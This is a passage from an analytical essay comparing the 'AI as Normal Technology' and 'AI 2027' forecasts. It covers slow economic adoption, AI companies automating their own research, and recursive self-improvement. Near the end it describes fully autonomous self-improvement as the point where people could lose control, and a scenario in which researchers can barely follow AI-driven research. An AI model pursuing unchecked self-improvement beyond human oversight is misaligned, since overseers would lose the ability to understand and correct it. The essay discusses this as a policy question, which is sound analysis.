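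All this fits *AI as Normal Technology*, but it is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, in which AI has also only "started to take jobs" by late 2026. Todd and most other forecasters expected small effects by now too. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from them in predicting that large effects will take decades, and twenty months is too short to test that.

### How both could be right

Capability can rise quickly while its economic effects come slowly. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year in revenue, about 0.3% of the US economy. Even if that revenue tripled every year, it would be only about 3% of today's economy after two years.

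In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also keeps its best models for its own research. The public first gets a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027, five months before OpenBrain develops superintelligence. Many offices could still be learning to use the previous year's tools when that happens. This takeoff would not count as slow under Christiano's test, because world output would not have doubled over four years first.

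Both teams accept much of this. In a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk in late 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Patel (2026) takes a similarly mixed view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expecting superintelligence by 2030 but rejecting the claim that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models are too poor at learning on the job.

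Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, still think a middle ground is hard to find, partly because the two forecasts call for different policies. Someone who expects superintelligence next year will want drastic restrictions, which Narayanan and Kapoor believe would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

### Do laboratories escape the limits on adoption?

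The two forecasts conflict most directly over AI companies' own use of AI. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy a product, satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and answer for mistakes that harm patients. An AI company already owns the model and employs some of the world's most skilled users, and a mistake may waste only an experiment. At Anthropic, AI's share of new code rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months. If AI research can go from invention to adoption that fast, the forty years that factories needed are a poor guide to its pace.

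Narayanan disagrees. Replying to an Anthropic chart of how far AI has automated the company's research tasks, he argues that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that automating a whole process is different from making faster progress. Once people can specify a task, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but just as necessary. The highest level of automation on the chart is still at 0%, and Narayanan thinks even 100% would bring no sudden change.

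Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users have gained much. AI Forecast Ledger cites a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. Narayanan also expects research to become less varied if everyone gets ideas from the same few models. In the original essay, he and Kapoor pointed out that the number of AI papers was doubling in under two years with no clear increase in the pace of new ideas, and that the field had neglected neural networks for decades.

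These are good reasons not to count code or papers as progress. But METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, and if its estimate is right, a good part of the extra output did turn into progress. Sceptics can fairly ask for more of the evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as close to the industry it monitors, and notes that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

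A doubling of research speed is also consistent with Narayanan's bottleneck, because it leaves people up to half the time that research used to take, whereas a 50-fold speed-up leaves them at most 2%. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research would slow by half if its people left in June 2027, but by September they can barely follow it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the three months in which AI learns to choose research directions as well as people do. Anthropic's own tests suggest that models are getting better at choosing directions, but the models still seldom beat a researcher who has chosen well.

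Narayanan has softened his position on what would follow if AI did learn this. In 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work, because the later stages of adoption would have to follow.

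He also now regards fully autonomous self-improvement as the point where people could lose control, and thinks governments would do better to regulate it than to limit training compute. Lifland (2026) goes much further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by talks with China on an international slowdown. If his team's new dates are right, governments may have less than a year to write the rule Narayanan proposes.
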